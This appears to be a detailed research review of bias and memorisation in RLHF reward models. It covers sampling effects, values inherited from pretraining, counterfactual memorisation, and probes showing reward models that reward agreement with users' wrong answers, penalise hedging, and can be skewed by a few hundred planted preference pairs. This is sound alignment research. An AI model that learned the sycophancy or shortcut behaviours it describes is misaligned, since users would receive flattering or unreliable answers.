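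Kirk and colleagues took more care to avoid a lopsided sample, but could not avoid one entirely. They matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and set quotas for other regions. But all the participants were English-speaking online workers, and about 65% were White. Recruitment also affected the prompts, since Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region.

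The choice of participants can also change which models rank highest. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the ranking of the top ten models varied widely. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among American participants than overall, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among Africans. The African result may be partly chance, because only about 6% of participants, or fewer than 100 people, were in Africa.

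### When a reward model disagrees with the raters

Researchers can also look for bias by working out what raises a trained reward model's scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) did this in *SEAL* with two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The developers trained the earlier model on three datasets about the quality of answers and summaries, and the later one on those three plus the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF.

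Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, are the qualities that HH-RLHF is meant to teach. The other 17, which they call spoiler features, included eloquence and a positive tone. They then regressed each model's scores on the labels, with a separate baseline for each prompt. Each coefficient is the number of points a feature adds to an answer's score when the other features stay the same.

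Harmlessness lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points in the earlier model but raised it by 2.09 points in the later one, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. Training on HH-RLHF thus increased the reward for harmlessness, as intended, and reduced the reward for eloquence, which it wasn't meant to strengthen. This counts against the strongest version of the second premise.

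The later model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the HH-RLHF pairs, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. In 18% of pairs, both models scored the rejected answer higher. In the other 8%, the earlier model had scored the preferred answer higher, and the additional training made the result worse. Although the later model had trained on this dataset, it had evidently not memorised every exception, unlike the model in the 100-pair example.

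Some of the resistance may reflect poor labels. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs. When it preferred one answer, it agreed with the raters in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both ranked incorrectly. So in many of the disputed pairs, the reward model may have been right and the rater careless. But GPT-4 Turbo is not an independent check. Revel and colleagues suggest that it and the reward model may represent helpfulness and harmlessness in similar ways, perhaps because of what they learned in pre-training. They also found that some of the labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

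Revel and colleagues tested the spoiler features more directly by having a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs, changing the tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positivity had a statistically significant effect. When a preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13%. The effect is small, but it comes from changing the text, so it is better evidence of a shortcut than a correlation in the original data would be.

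### What the pretrained model contributes

Two reward models trained on identical comparisons can still have different values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. Each model scored possible one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The answers came from word lists that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals (such as "freedom" and "success"), while communion covers relationships (such as "love" and "family").

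The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. These differences are relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

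Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models themselves by comparing the probabilities Gemma and Llama assigned to each word as an answer. The split was already present after pre-training, before any tuning to follow instructions.

The ten reward models differed in other ways too, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same preference pairs, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. When both were trained on the 77,000 pairs in the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing.

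They also trained on subsets of another dataset, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. Changing the source of the pairs had little effect, but adding more pairs narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate that gap. A third model, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma, and the gap between Qwen and the other two remained after 100,000 pairs.

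Reward models may keep the leanings they started with because few preference pairs depend on whether an answer favours freedom or love. Christian and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their evidence also comes mostly from one-word answers to unusual questions, which may not predict well how a reward model scores several paragraphs of advice.

Still, the dataset alone can't explain the bias in the controlled experiment, because both models were trained on the same data. Verhoeven and colleagues did roughly the reverse, training the same Llama model on two datasets, and found that the artefacts it picked up also depended on the data. In the PRISM dataset, the most important artefact was which model had written the answer, and in the Community Alignment dataset it was the recruitment wave. But they used only Llama models, so a reward model built on Gemma or Qwen might pick up different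 artefacts from the same pairs.

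## What reward models were found to memorise

The third premise is that reward models learn shortcuts and memorise the exceptions. The linear model in the 100-pair example did both, but we chose its features so that it would. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in reward models they trained on the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets.

Earlier work on memorisation in RLHF mostly dealt with the privacy and copyright risks of a chat assistant repeating text from its training data. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found a low risk that an assistant would memorise its reward model's training data. Verhoeven and colleagues instead studied whether a reward model ranks a pair of responses correctly only because it has already seen that pair's label.

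### When memorising helps

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that accurate models sometimes have to memorise, although a model that has only stored its training labels may have learned nothing that applies to new cases.

His argument starts from the long tail of many datasets, the rare kinds of example that together make up a substantial share of the data. A collection of bird photographs contains common species in ordinary poses, but also many combinations of species, angle and background that appear only once. If the other photographs don't help a classifier label one of these, it can fit that photograph only by memorising the label.

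The value of memorising a photograph depends on how often the same kind will turn up again. If it almost never will, memorising it gains nothing. If that kind makes up about one in every n cases, where n is the number of training examples, memorising one example will probably help with others like it. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these situations, so a classifier that memorises the useful examples has to memorise useless ones too.

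Feldman calculated how much less accurate a classifier would be if it didn't memorise. Suppose there are 50,000 kinds of example and 50,000 training examples, and the kinds follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples would then be the only example of their kind. The best possible error rate in this case is about 15%, and a classifier that didn't fit the training data well would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

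Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. About 32% of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. A score of 1 means that the classifier always labels an example correctly when trained on it and never does when not trained on it. Removing all of these examples lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test photographs for which exactly one memorised training example made a significant difference. In most cases the two photographs looked alike.

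*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can also combine rare features it has memorised separately.

These benefits depend on the labels being reliable. In Feldman's calculation, the value of memorising an example is proportional to how much more likely its label is to be right than the alternatives. If a mislabelled example is of a common kind, the other examples show the correct label, and memorising the mislabelled one can do harm. Feldman notes that the usual benchmarks contain few wrong labels. Preference data are noisier, since even screened raters often disagree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising can make a model worse when the error rate is high, and that it is unclear how far results like Feldman's extend to typical datasets.

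The same uncertainty about exceptions arises when training a reward model. A rater who preferred a one-word answer to a detailed one may have had a good reason that applies to other prompts, or may have clicked the wrong button. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that during training, mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of a rare group.

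### Counterfactual memorisation

Feldman also gave a formal definition of memorising a label. Applied to a preference pair, it becomes

counterfactual memorisation = trained probability − held-out probability

The trained probability is the average probability of the right ranking among reward models trained on the pair. The held-out probability is the same average among otherwise similar models that were not trained on it. If the two are equal, training on the pair did not change how well the models ranked it.

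In the 100-pair example, training gave every pair a margin of 1. Without its memory weight, an ordinary pair had a margin of 0.81 and an exception had a margin of −0.64. The sigmoid formula turns these margins into probabilities.

| Type of pair | Trained probability | Held-out probability | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Exception | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

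Leaving out each pair in turn and retraining the model on the other 99 gives the same two differences to two decimal places. The model memorises the exceptions about ten times as much as the ordinary pairs. The shortcut gives the exceptions a low probability when they are held out, and memorisation accounts for the rise from 0.34 to 0.73.

The memorisation score is the difference between a pair's trained and held-out probabilities, so it doesn't show whether they are high or low. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 gets the same score as one with 0.3 and 0.2, although the models rank the first pair well and the second badly. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore plotted every pair by both probabilities. Both were high for most pairs, so the reward models could rank those pairs without having seen them. Pairs with a high memorisation score were rare.

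### Twenty-five reward models for each dataset

Measuring memorisation exactly would require a separate training run for each of the PRISM dataset's 57,900 pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues used a method that needed less computation, similar to the one Feldman and Zhang had used for photographs. They trained 25 reward models on different parts of each dataset and compared the models trained on a pair with those that were not. Each participant's pairs were in 20 of the 25 training sets.

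Verhoeven and colleagues left out all of a participant's pairs together, so that a model couldn't learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to another. However, participants supplied an average of about 41 pairs each in the PRISM dataset and 178 in the Community Alignment dataset, and a model that trained on one of a participant's pairs also trained on the rest. If answer A beat B and B beat C in its training data, the model can work out that A beat C without having memorised that pair. The memorisation score therefore partly reflects what the model learned about the participant. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that scores varied much more among one participant's pairs than between participants, so it is unlikely to explain most of the differences in scores.

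The reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about 1 billion parameters. Verhoeven and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the preferred answers, then trained it for three passes through the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. They trained only low-rank adapters, small additions to a network whose original weights stay fixed. The adapters had 22.5 million parameters, about 2% of the total. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several studies in which adapters memorised less than full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning might have produced more memorisation here.

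To find out which pairs the reward models memorised, the researchers labelled each answer for 84 features, including length, emotional tone, politeness and whether the answer complied with the request. For compliance and sycophancy, they used labels from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They added information from the datasets, such as which model wrote an answer and who rated it. They then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's trained probability, held-out probability and memorisation score from the information about the rater and the differences between the two answers.

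Finally, they used Shapley values to divide each prediction among the features. A Shapley value measures how far a feature moved a prediction above or below the average. The table gives the average size of these shifts for the most relevant groups of features. These averages indicate relative importance and are not percentage points.

| Feature group | PRISM: trained | PRISM: held-out | PRISM: memorisation | Community: trained | Community: held-out | Community: memorisation |
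|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| User margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Rater's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusals and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Emotion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
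| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Using these features, the small network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation scores in the PRISM dataset and about a third in the Community Alignment dataset, leaving most of it unexplained. The Shapley values describe the small network, and only indirectly the reward models it imitates. Verhoeven and colleagues present the results as associations and say that establishing causes would require editing the reward models' internal representations.

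### Memorising strong preferences

The first pattern Verhoeven and colleagues report is that the reward models memorised pairs with a large user margin more than pairs with a small one. The user margin is how much more a rater liked the preferred answer. In the PRISM dataset, the trained probability rose steadily with the user margin, while the held-out probability hardly changed except at the extremes.

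Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation. They argue that an ideal reward model would use general rules for obvious pairs and memorise only difficult ones, such as those whose answers differ only subtly. In their view, the Bradley-Terry loss may encourage the opposite, because a model can keep reducing the loss by widening the score margin on pairs it already ranks correctly.

A strong preference is obvious only to the person who holds it. Judging by their held-out probabilities, the reward models predicted preferences hardly any better on new pairs with a large user margin than on other new pairs. They may have failed to learn what makes people feel strongly about an answer. Or the text may not reveal this, because some participants move a slider further than others to express the same preference.

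#### The margin in the loss

The PRISM result may have another explanation. Verhoeven and colleagues included the user margin in the loss for that dataset, so the reward models' training depended directly on it. They sorted the user margins into four groups of equal size and gave the groups values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, following the developers of Llama 2, an earlier Meta model. The probability in the loss then depends on both the score margin and this value.

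The effect depends on whether the value is subtracted from the score margin or added to it. The table shows a pair that already has a score margin of 2.

| User margin | Value that enters the sigmoid | Loss | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Largest quarter, with subtraction | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Largest quarter, with addition | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

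With subtraction, the prediction error for a strong preference is more than twice that for a weak one, so training pushes the strong preference's two scores further apart. A pair in the largest quarter needs a score margin of 3 to reach the same loss as a pair in the smallest quarter with a score margin of 2. The trained probability would then rise with the user margin partly because of the loss itself. With addition, the pair in the largest quarter needs a score margin of only 1, so the loss would weaken this pattern.

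Verhoeven and colleagues' printed formula adds the user margin, but the plus sign is probably a mistake. The same formula also wrongly subtracts the preferred answer's score from itself instead of subtracting the rejected answer's score. They trained their models with TRL, an open-source library developed by Hugging Face. A copy of an earlier version of TRL's reward trainer, hosted on Hugging Face, subtracts the margin, and the *TRL documentation* describes this option as following the Llama 2 paper. We would also expect subtraction to produce the observed pattern. If the study did use subtraction, the PRISM result can't show that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss causes reward models to memorise strong preferences.

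#### Does the second dataset settle the matter?

The Community Alignment dataset offers a partial check on whether the modified loss explains this pattern. It records only which answer a person liked best, so the loss included no user margin. User margin was still the most important group of features, with a value of 0.83 for the trained probability and 0.47 for memorisation, so the modified loss can't explain the pattern in this dataset.

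However, Verhoeven and colleagues estimated the "user margin" in this dataset from the choices that different people made on the same prompt. It therefore measures how much people agreed, whereas the PRISM margin measures how strongly one person felt.

Disagreement between people must lower the trained probability, however the model uses what it has memorised. Suppose ten people compare the same two answers and nine prefer A. The reward model's input doesn't identify who made each choice, so its best prediction for A is a probability of 0.9. Its average probability for the ten labels is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the ten people split evenly, the average can't exceed 0.5.

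This doesn't explain the higher memorisation scores. When one participant's pairs are left out of the training data, other people's choices on the same prompt usually remain, so agreement should raise the held-out probability too. It did, but by less than it raised the trained probability. Prompts that only one person answered could account for part of the gap. A single choice looks unanimous, and the held-out models have no other choices on that prompt to learn from. If the estimate counted these choices as large margins, memorisation would appear to increase with agreement.

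#### Weak preferences and noisy labels

Even if reward models do memorise strong preferences more than weak ones, this may be appropriate, because labels for weak preferences are less reliable. In the PRISM dataset, a pair of answers rated 71 and 70 gets the same label as a pair rated 90 and 10, although a slight movement of the slider would have reversed the label only for the first pair.

By Feldman's reasoning, memorising the label for a weak preference is much less valuable than memorising the label for a strong one. A label with a 55% chance of being right has an advantage of 10 percentage points over the alternative. A label with a 95% chance has an advantage of 90 points, so it is about nine times as valuable to memorise. A reward model that memorised every weak preference would store many labels that depended on chance differences in where the slider was set.

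Weak preferences also include some cases that a good reward model should get right. Two long answers about a medicine may look almost equally good to a rater, even though one gives the wrong dose. In other cases, no ranking is right for everyone. Asking the same people to compare the same answers again would help to tell these cases apart, because a weak preference that someone repeats is more likely to be worth learning than one that changes from day to day.

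### Memorising how the dataset was made

The second pattern is dataset-level bias. In the PRISM dataset, the most important feature group for memorisation was which model wrote each answer, with a value of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for user margin.

The reward models ranked chat models in a similar order to participants, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.85. They also favoured particular chat models more consistently than people did. The correlation between a chat model's average score when its answer won and its average score when its answer lost was 0.80 for the reward models and 0.69 for people's ratings.

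This favouritism caused errors when a popular model's answer lost to a less popular one's. For these pairs, the trained probability was moderately lower than average, but the held-out probability was much lower. As in the 100-pair example, the reward models seem to have learned a general rule, that popular models give better answers, and memorised exceptions to it. When the same model had written both answers, the rule didn't apply, and the trained probability was lower too.

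A popular model may write better answers. The 84 features cover length, tone and compliance, but not accuracy or usefulness, so the identity of the model could stand in for quality that Verhoeven and colleagues didn't measure. Unmeasured quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the PRISM participants' favourite models changed with the type of conversation, but the study can't show how much of the effect is a shortcut.

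The evidence that model identity affects memorisation also depends on how one measures importance. When Verhoeven and colleagues used each group of features on its own, model identity explained 27% of the variation in trained probability and 12% in held-out probability, but only 2% in memorisation, compared with 21% for user margin. Model identity may matter mainly in combination with other features, so its first place in the Shapley ranking should be treated with caution.

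In the Community Alignment dataset, the corresponding artefact was the second recruitment wave. Information about the rater was the second most important group of features for memorisation, largely because of participants with no more than secondary schooling. Almost all of these participants came from the second wave, and they supplied about 22% of the pairs. The reward models ranked their pairs less accurately than other participants' pairs, even after training on them, and the difference was larger on held-out pairs.

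Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised this characteristic of the raters. But a shortcut for recognising the second wave should have helped the models with new participants from that wave, because most of the others were still in the training data. Instead, the models did especially badly on second-wave participants they hadn't trained on. It seems more likely that the general rules didn't fit this group's choices. Their preferences may have differed from the majority's and from one another's, or their labels may have been noisier. Either would make the models memorise individual pairs without learning anything specific about the wave.

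### Length, compliance and refusals

The third pattern concerns simple rules of thumb. In the PRISM dataset, length and complexity mattered more than twice as much for held-out pairs as for trained ones. The number of different words in an answer had the largest effect of any single measure in this group. When the preferred answer was much longer or more complex, the reward models tended to rank the pair correctly whether or not they had trained on it. When it was shorter, they did worse on pairs they had not trained on. This happened despite the instruction to keep answers short.

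Compliance had a similar effect. The next table shows how much the small network's predictions change on average when the preferred answer has a feature that the rejected answer lacks. Again, the units are useful only for comparison.

| Feature of the preferred answer only | Pairs in which the answers differ | Effect on trained probability | Effect on held-out probability | Effect on memorisation |
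|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies fully | 35% | +0.18 | +0.30 | −0.12 |
| Complies partly | 23% | +0.14 | +0.39 | −0.25 |
| Includes a disclaimer | 2% | −0.12 | −0.21 | +0.11 |
| Includes meta-commentary | 12% | −0.11 | −0.22 | +0.11 |
| Refuses | 2% | −0.07 | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 15% | −0.07 | −0.18 | +0.12 |
| Validates the user | 8% | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.05 |

Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models naturally favour compliance and have to memorise refusals. The figures support the first claim better than the second. Outright refusal made pairs harder to rank both before and after training, but its effect on memorisation was close to zero. The two answers differed in whether they refused outright in fewer than 1,000 of the 57,900 pairs, so this estimate is uncertain. The evidence for memorised refusals comes more from disclaimers and meta-commentary,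 which Verhoeven and colleagues treat as signs of non-compliance.

Neither rule shows up clearly in the Community Alignment dataset. Held-out probability tended to be slightly higher when the preferred answer had more words, but lower when it had more sentences. Only about 0.01% of pairs (roughly 14) differed in whether an answer refused, which is too few to show whether reward models memorise refusals.

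Sycophancy contributed little overall in either dataset. In PRISM, the reward models slightly favoured answers that validated the user. Accepting the user's framing without question had a larger effect in the opposite direction. When people preferred an answer that accepted the framing, the reward models were more likely to rank the pair wrongly unless they had trained on that pair. These results give little support to the idea that reward models learn a single, general preference for flattery, although the labels came from a small language model and may not capture flattery well.

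One of the rarer features shows why memorisation can be useful. In about 1% of PRISM pairs, one answer was in English and the other wasn't. When people preferred the non-English answer, the held-out probability fell substantially, but the trained probability did not. The reward models had apparently learned to favour English answers and memorised the exceptions. A person who asks a question in Spanish may have a good reason to want a Spanish answer, so these exceptions plausibly belong to Feldman's long tail. The models lacked a general rule for when another language is appropriate.

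#### Does a rule of thumb get too much weight?

Verhoeven and colleagues say that reward models "overgeneralize" a feature when it matters more on held-out pairs than on trained ones, but a good feature could produce the same result. In the 100-pair example, memory gives every training pair a margin of 1, so the probability depends on length and quality only for held-out pairs. If some answers were much better than their rivals and others only slightly better, quality would matter more on held-out pairs, just as length does.

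This comparison therefore shows that a reward model uses a feature, but not that it gives the feature too much weight. To show that a model overweights length, researchers would have to compare how much length affects the scores with how much it affects people's choices between otherwise equal answers. The errors on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer are consistent with overweighting, but even the best possible predictor would make some such errors if length helped to predict people's preferences.

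#### Features found automatically

Verhoeven and colleagues also looked for features without choosing them in advance. They adapted the sparse autoencoder method that Movva and colleagues used, adding a classifier that predicted how well the reward models did on a pair before and after training. This steered the autoencoder towards features that distinguished memorised pairs from others.

The results on the PRISM dataset agreed with the earlier analysis. In pairs that the models ranked well whether or not they had trained on them, the preferred answers tended to be long, neutral and compliant. In the most memorised pairs, the preferred answers were often brief, sometimes a single word. Pairs with middling results in both cases included opinions on controversial political topics, where people could reasonably prefer different answers, so memorising one person's choice would not help a reward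 model predict another's.

The second method is not fully independent of the first, because it analyses the same 25 reward models and the same estimates of memorisation. Some of the descriptions that Verhoeven and colleagues kept also matched their features poorly, with correlations as low as 0.22 in both datasets. In the Community Alignment dataset, they found it hard to distinguish the groups of pairs. Formatting came up in every group, which suggests that no simple rule about headings or lists explains what the models memorised there.

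### Training time, sample size and model size

Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained the reward models for longer than was best for predicting preferences, following an earlier study of memorisation in translation models. Accuracy on new pairs was highest after one pass through the data, at 65% for the PRISM dataset and 72% for Community Alignment. After three passes, it had fallen to 63% and 69%. The loss also dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, a sign that the models had memorised pairs from the previous one.

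Stopping training after one pass would probably reduce how much a reward model memorises, but not necessarily how many shortcuts it learns. Verhoeven and colleagues do not report memorisation scores after a single pass, so we can't tell from their results how much of each pattern would remain.

The estimates for individual pairs are also imprecise, because each held-out probability is an average over only five reward models. The standard error would be 0.22 if each model were equally likely to be completely right or completely wrong about a pair, but it is probably lower because reward models' probabilities usually fall between those extremes. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and left each example out of about 600 of them, which would reduce the error to 0.02 under the same assumption. Much of the noise averages out across thousands of pairs, but it makes rare features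 such as refusals harder to study.

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the PRISM analysis with a 3-billion-parameter model, holding each pair out of only two runs. The most important groups of features stayed the same. The larger model had slightly higher trained probabilities but did not do much better on held-out pairs, so most of its advantage came from memorising more. Both models are from the Llama 3.2 family and are small compared with leading reward models. Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models with more than 10 billion parameters.

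They also did not test directly whether memorisation made their reward models worse. They infer from the kinds of pairs the models memorised that it did little good. A more direct test, based on Feldman and Zhang's removal experiment, would be to retrain a reward model without its most memorised pairs and compare it with one trained without an equal number of random pairs. If the first model did better on new pairs, the memorised labels were probably noise. If it did worse, especially on brief answers, refusals and other unusual preferences, the original model had learned something from those exceptions that its general rules missed.

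## Shortcuts in widely used reward models, and why benchmarks miss them

Verhoeven and colleagues studied small reward models deliberately trained for too long, so their findings might not apply to the ones developers download and use. Researchers can test those models without seeing their training data by changing one feature of an answer and checking whether the score changes. If leading reward models fail these tests but do well on benchmarks, that supports the fourth premise, that ordinary tests miss shortcuts.

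### Five biases in five reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on five public reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers used the same training process on different language models, and the fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Fein and colleagues describe these four as at or near the state of the art, and Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when they tested it. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

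The table gives percentages, except where it says otherwise.

| Test | DeBERTa | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Ai2-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 score | 26.4 | 69.8 | 85.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| Picks a short correct answer over a wrong one | 49.5 | 79.3 | 84.9 | 81.2 | 75.2 |
| Picks a long correct answer over a wrong one | 83.7 | 67.5 | 71.0 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
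| Accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure (points) | 9.4 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
| Agrees with a user's wrong answer | 63.3 | 43.1 | 23.7 | 58.3 | 30.8 |
| Agrees with a user's correct answer | 60.2 | 84.0 | 95.9 | 99.6 | 89.3 |
| Accuracy gap between first and last option, maths (points) | 37.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 24.3 |
| Average correlation with a chat model's style (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

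To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues had a Llama model solve school maths problems many times. They chose a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length for each problem, then had the model lengthen the correct one from an average of 171 words to 477. A reward model with no length bias would pick the correct solution equally often before and after the lengthening. The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing before it but was right 84% of the time after, so it was responding to length rather than to the maths.

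The four newer models had the opposite bias. They were less accurate when the correct answer was long, probably because their developers overcorrected when curating the training data to remove a preference for long answers. The penalty may apply mostly to padding. Among 64 ordinary solutions to the same maths problem, length had almost no correlation with the newer models' scores (between −0.02 and 0.03), compared with 0.30 for DeBERTa.

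To test for overconfidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. But when both answers were wrong, the five models generally scored the plain one higher. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged one higher in only 1–10% of cases, depending on the question set. The only clear exception was the Ai2 model, which scored the hedged one higher 63% of the time on one of the four question sets. Hedging a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was already low.

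To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model got right when the user made no suggestion, then added a sentence in which the user proposed a wrong answer. The reward models switched to the user's answer in 24–63% of cases. Skywork-Llama-8B did so in 51% of cases on maths but only 12% on a set of general-knowledge questions. Verhoeven and colleagues found that sycophancy had little effect in the PRISM dataset, but they measured how far an answer validated the user or accepted the user's framing, whereas Fein and colleagues tested agreement with plainly false answers.

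A discriminative reward model scores one answer at a time, so it cannot favour whichever of two answers comes first. But a prompt may contain a list of options, and the position of the correct option affected the scores. The newer models did better when the correct option came first, and DeBERTa did better when it came last. This bias was uneven, with Skywork-Llama-8B showing a gap of 24 points on maths but no more than about 3 on the other three question sets.

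The last test checked whether reward models favour the style of particular chat models. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the others. They then correlated this measure with the reward models' scores for 4,800 answers to real users' prompts. The correlations were weak on average, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Two of the five are built on Llama, so those two were not just favouring relatives of their own base model. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the other tests provide, because the researchers did not edit the answers, and text typical of a better chat model may be better.

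The edited answers show that wording changes the scores, but not why it does. As with flattery, a penalty for hedging could be a shortcut or reflect what raters really prefer.

### Simple and complex biases

Fein and colleagues divide the biases into simple and complex ones. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers and computes the score from that list. To find how these numbers reflect length, the researchers subtracted the average list for short answers from the average list for long ones. The difference gives a direction, which they could then remove from every answer's list. They call a bias simple if removing one or a few such directions reduces it without much loss of accuracy. Length, hedging and option order are simple, though the method worked better on some models than others. Sycophancy and sensitivity to style are complex.

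They also trained a linear classifier on the lists of numbers to tell two kinds of answer apart, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.84–1.00 at telling long answers from short ones, and 0.51–0.77 after they removed one direction. For sycophancy, it had to distinguish agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a correct one, and it scored only 0.49–0.77 before any direction was removed. The reward models represent the two kinds of agreement so similarly that removing the harmful kind also removes the useful kind.

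The boundary is less clear for the other biases. The classifier scored 0.66–0.85 on style, and removing one direction brought this close to 0.5 for four of the five models, as expected of a simple bias. Option order is supposed to be simple, but for two models the classifier scored only about 0.65 before the removal. Fein and colleagues present the division as describing which biases a simple correction can fix. That reading is safer than treating the division as a claim about how the models store the biases.

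### Lists, bold type and emojis

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether formatting alone can change which answer wins. They removed a feature, such as bold type, from answers and used several preference models to compare the versions with and without it, with 200 pairs for each feature. The table shows how often the version with the feature won, counting a tie as half a win.

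| Model | Type | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Discriminative | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | FsfairX after further training on debiased data | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% |
| ArmoRM | Scores several qualities separately | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| Skywork-Critic | Generative judge | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
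| Zephyr | Implicit (DPO) | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 58% |

An unbiased model would score about 50%, give or take 7 points for chance. All the models except Zephyr strongly favoured bold type. The two generative judges favoured all four features, so format bias is not limited to discriminative reward models.

People like some formatting too. In a set of about 50,000 human votes from LMArena, lists appeared in 39% of preferred answers and 32% of rejected ones. This difference is much smaller than the one between the versions in the table, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

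Zhang and colleagues also showed how little data it takes to create such a bias. They removed every preference pair that contained the feature they were studying, which left about 71,600 pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added about 100 pairs (0.14% of the dataset) in which the answer with a list always won, this rose to 71.5%. With about 500 such pairs (0.7%), it reached 77.5%.

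In the 100-pair example, the exceptions limited the length weight. Here, the researchers had removed all the evidence against lists, so even a few biased pairs had a large effect. A real dataset would usually contain some pairs where the answer with a list lost, and 100 biased pairs might then matter less.

Preferences about format can also depend on the prompt. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested Skywork-Llama-8B, the leader in Fein and colleagues' group. Adding a list changed its score by an average of only 0.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts, but added 2.30 points when users asked how to do an everyday task. An average over all prompts would have hidden this preference, which may be appropriate rather than a shortcut, since instructions are often easier to follow as a list.

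### Finding biases without naming them first

In all these tests, researchers looked for a bias they already suspected, involving length, flattery or bold type. Wang and colleagues developed a search that can find biases nobody has thought of.

The researchers first collect answers from several chat models and score them with the reward model. A language model reads the answers and scores, then suggests features that seem more common among the high-scoring answers. Another language model rewrites answers to add or remove each suggested feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average but makes a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, more likely to prefer the version without it. The search keeps the most promising features, uses a language model to propose variations, and repeats. Finally, the researchers test the remaining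 features on new prompts with three different rewriting models and keep only those that people would find undesirable.

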